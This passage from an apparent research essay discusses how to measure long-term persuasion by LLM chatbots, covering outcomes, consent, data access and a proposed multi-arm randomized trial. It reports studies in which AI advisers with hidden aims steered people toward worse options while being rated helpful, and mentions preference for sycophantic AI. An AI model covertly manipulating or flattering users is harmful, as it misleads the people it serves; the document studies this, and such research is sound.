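All these designs could precisely measure the wrong outcome. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that the field has defined persuasion too narrowly, as a short-term change in one person's attitude after one stimulus. In their own field, communication, persuasion is a process over time that includes behaviour, lasting revision of beliefs and changes in how people look for information. They want researchers to measure what people believe a chatbot is, whose interests they think it serves, and whether they check its claims or defer to it.

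Wardle and colleagues base their argument on a close reading of transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiment. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Such people count as unmoved in a survey, but they may have left more firmly convinced, or less willing to trust the next chatbot. Wardle and colleagues also object that experimenters cannot control the treatment, since a short prompt produced 1.4 million words of different conversations. This is less of a problem than they suggest, because random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect of sending canvassers, who never have the same conversation twice either. It is harder to know whether the result would hold for another prompt or model. Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised trials remain essential, and researchers can add interviews and read the transcripts as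 part of a trial.

Among the additional outcomes, researchers should prioritize the accuracy of people's beliefs, because it distinguishes informing people from misleading them. They should also ask how confident people are in their views.

Studies should measure behaviour separately from beliefs because it can change when beliefs don't. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their budgets. The AI mostly advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations translated into planned and actual spending, but had little effect on their uncertainty or their understanding of economics. In politics, researchers could record donations, petition signatures and, where the law allows, turnout from public records.

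An average can also hide a change in the diversity of views. Opinions may converge as people take advice from the same model, or spread apart as it agrees with everyone. A study with 4,100 people per arm could detect a change of about 4% in the standard deviation of opinions. Relations between political camps also matter. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a two-wave experiment with a chatbot that took on a partisan identity, measured Democrats' and Republicans' positions on issues, how they felt about each other, and whether they would talk to the other side again.

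Reliance on AI is both an outcome and a way for AI to influence people later. *Tailored to you* measured over-reliance, how much people disclosed about themselves and whether they regretted it. A long study could add a behavioural test by giving people a question that the chatbot gets plainly wrong and recording who checks its answer.

Finally, researchers should ask whether people endorse the influence once they know about it, not just whether they liked the chatbot. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the advisers had a hidden aim of steering people to a worse option, and one of these also had a set of influence tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), preferences for the worse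 options rose by up to 38 percentage points. Yet in the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants called the two manipulative advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In a choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of participants preferred the sycophantic AI, mostly because it understood them and was easy to talk to.

It would be better for researchers to show each person how their rating had changed and what the chatbot had been told to do, then ask whether they want to keep the new view. Some will say yes to avoid looking foolish, and others will say no because they dislike being steered. People who talked to a balanced chatbot should therefore see their own changes and answer the same question, to show how often people reject a change of view when the chatbot wasn't steering them.

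### Consent, correction and access

Telling people about covert persuasion in advance may weaken its effect, as disclosure did in political experiments, although Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss when debunking conspiracy theories. Researchers can tell participants in every arm that some versions of the app may favour one side of some issues, ask for their consent, and promise to reveal at the end which versions did. This keeps the comparison fair but makes all participants a little warier than ordinary users, so the study will probably underestimate the effect. Researchers could estimate by how much by giving random subsets of participants a vaguer or more specific notice.

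These studies would still need participants' consent. Wardle and colleagues call the secret experiment on Reddit unethical, noting that it was run without permission and broke the forum's rules. They propose an independent board to advise on which persuasion studies are acceptable. Such a board would have to consider that group designs may also change the views of friends who never signed up. Recruiting only groups in which every member agrees to take part would help, but it can't cover the members' families.

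Correcting participants promptly conflicts with measuring how long persuasion lasts. Costello and colleagues corrected people within minutes of promoting conspiracy theories to them, but a study of lasting influence has to leave participants uncorrected for months. Researchers can avoid this conflict by having the chatbot use only accurate facts, selected to favor one side of a policy question on which reasonable people disagree. They couldn't use this design to study how long the effects of lies last, which is a real but acceptable loss. They would debrief participants by presenting the other side of the argument, then survey them a month later to see whether the debriefing worked. Wardle and colleagues point out that most guidance on debriefing assumes a single article or post, not months of dialogue. Researchers should also avoid issues that are about to come to a vote, and let an independent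 committee stop the trial early if participants come to harm.

AI companies hold the conversation records that would show who was exposed to what. For the 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies, Meta collaborated with academics and gave them unusual access to its data, under safeguards meant to protect their independence. The X team didn't need the company's cooperation because X lets users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers could assign a setting and record what people saw through a browser extension. A study app or an extension could do the same for chatbots, but only for people who install it. Both approaches carry a privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about their health and their politics, and Wardle and colleagues warn that removing names may not make transcripts anonymous. To reduce that risk, software on the participant's own device could count political exchanges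 and send only the counts, with full transcripts available to a few approved researchers.

Frequent model updates are another obstacle. Researchers can use an open model, which nobody can withdraw, or a fixed version of a commercial one, and accept that it will be out of date by the end. They can also make the updates part of the study. If a company moved users to each new version on randomly chosen dates, every update would become a small experiment. At the least, researchers should publish the prompts and record which version answered each message.

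An unexposed control group may be the hardest thing to find. DellaVigna and Kaplan had a mild form of this problem because many people in towns without Fox News on cable watched it anyway, possibly by satellite. Instead of assuming that nobody in those towns watched, they divided the estimated effect by the difference in viewing between towns with and without the channel. The same correction works for chatbots as long as some difference in use remains. As that difference disappears, researchers can compare different leanings or amounts of use instead, or a company can keep a random 1% of its users on a balanced version for several years. These designs can show whether a particular feature of chatbots is moving opinion, but not what opinion would have been in a world without chatbots.

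### A combined protocol

One study could cover most of these questions with about 30,000 participants, somewhat fewer than in the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiment. Participants would already be regular chatbot users and would use a study app for a year to ask ordinary questions. The app would run a fixed model that makes only accurate claims. Every arm would have the same consent form and surveys.

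| Arm | People recruited | Treatment | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3,000 | Balanced answers for 12 months | Comparison for the other arms |
| Leaning | 6,000 | Slight lean for 12 months, half in each direction | Does a shared lean move people in ordinary use? |
| Leaning, then balanced | 6,000 | Slight lean for 6 months, half in each direction, then balance | Does the shift last? |
| One conversation | 1,500 | One openly persuasive conversation in month 12 | How large is a single effect? |
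| Monthly conversations | 1,500 | The same kind of conversation every month | Do effects add up? |
| Massed conversations | 1,500 | Twelve such conversations in month 12 | Does spacing matter? |
| Groups | 10,500 | 1,050 groups of ten, in which none, two or five members have monthly conversations | Do effects spread? |

Surveys would measure attitudes, accuracy, confidence, behaviour and reliance twice before the start, then in months 3, 6, 12 and 18. After the month-18 survey, participants would learn what their app had done, say whether they endorse any change, and read the other side of the argument. A final survey in month 19 would check whether this correction worked. If 69% of people stay to the end and baseline measures explain 70% of the variance, the margin of error for the 12-month lean would be about half a point either way on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 28.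 The groups would be large enough to detect a spillover of about 2 points if 5% of the remaining variance is between groups.

Concern should rise if the effect of the lean keeps growing between months 6 and 12, and if people whose app stopped leaning halfway still hold most of their shift a year later. It should rise further if monthly conversations leave a shift of about 17 points at month 18, or if untreated friends move in the same direction. Concern should fall if the lean's effect is close to zero with a narrow margin of error, if monthly conversations leave no larger a shift than a single conversation does, and if friends pull people back toward their earlier views. The study could still miss a half-point effect, so a null result would lower the upper limit on cumulative influence without ruling it out.

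The other outcomes determine what kind of influence it is. A lasting shift of 5 points would be evidence of manipulation if people knew less than before and disowned their new view when they learned how it came about. If they knew more and were content to keep the view, the shift would be a reason to watch who controls the model.
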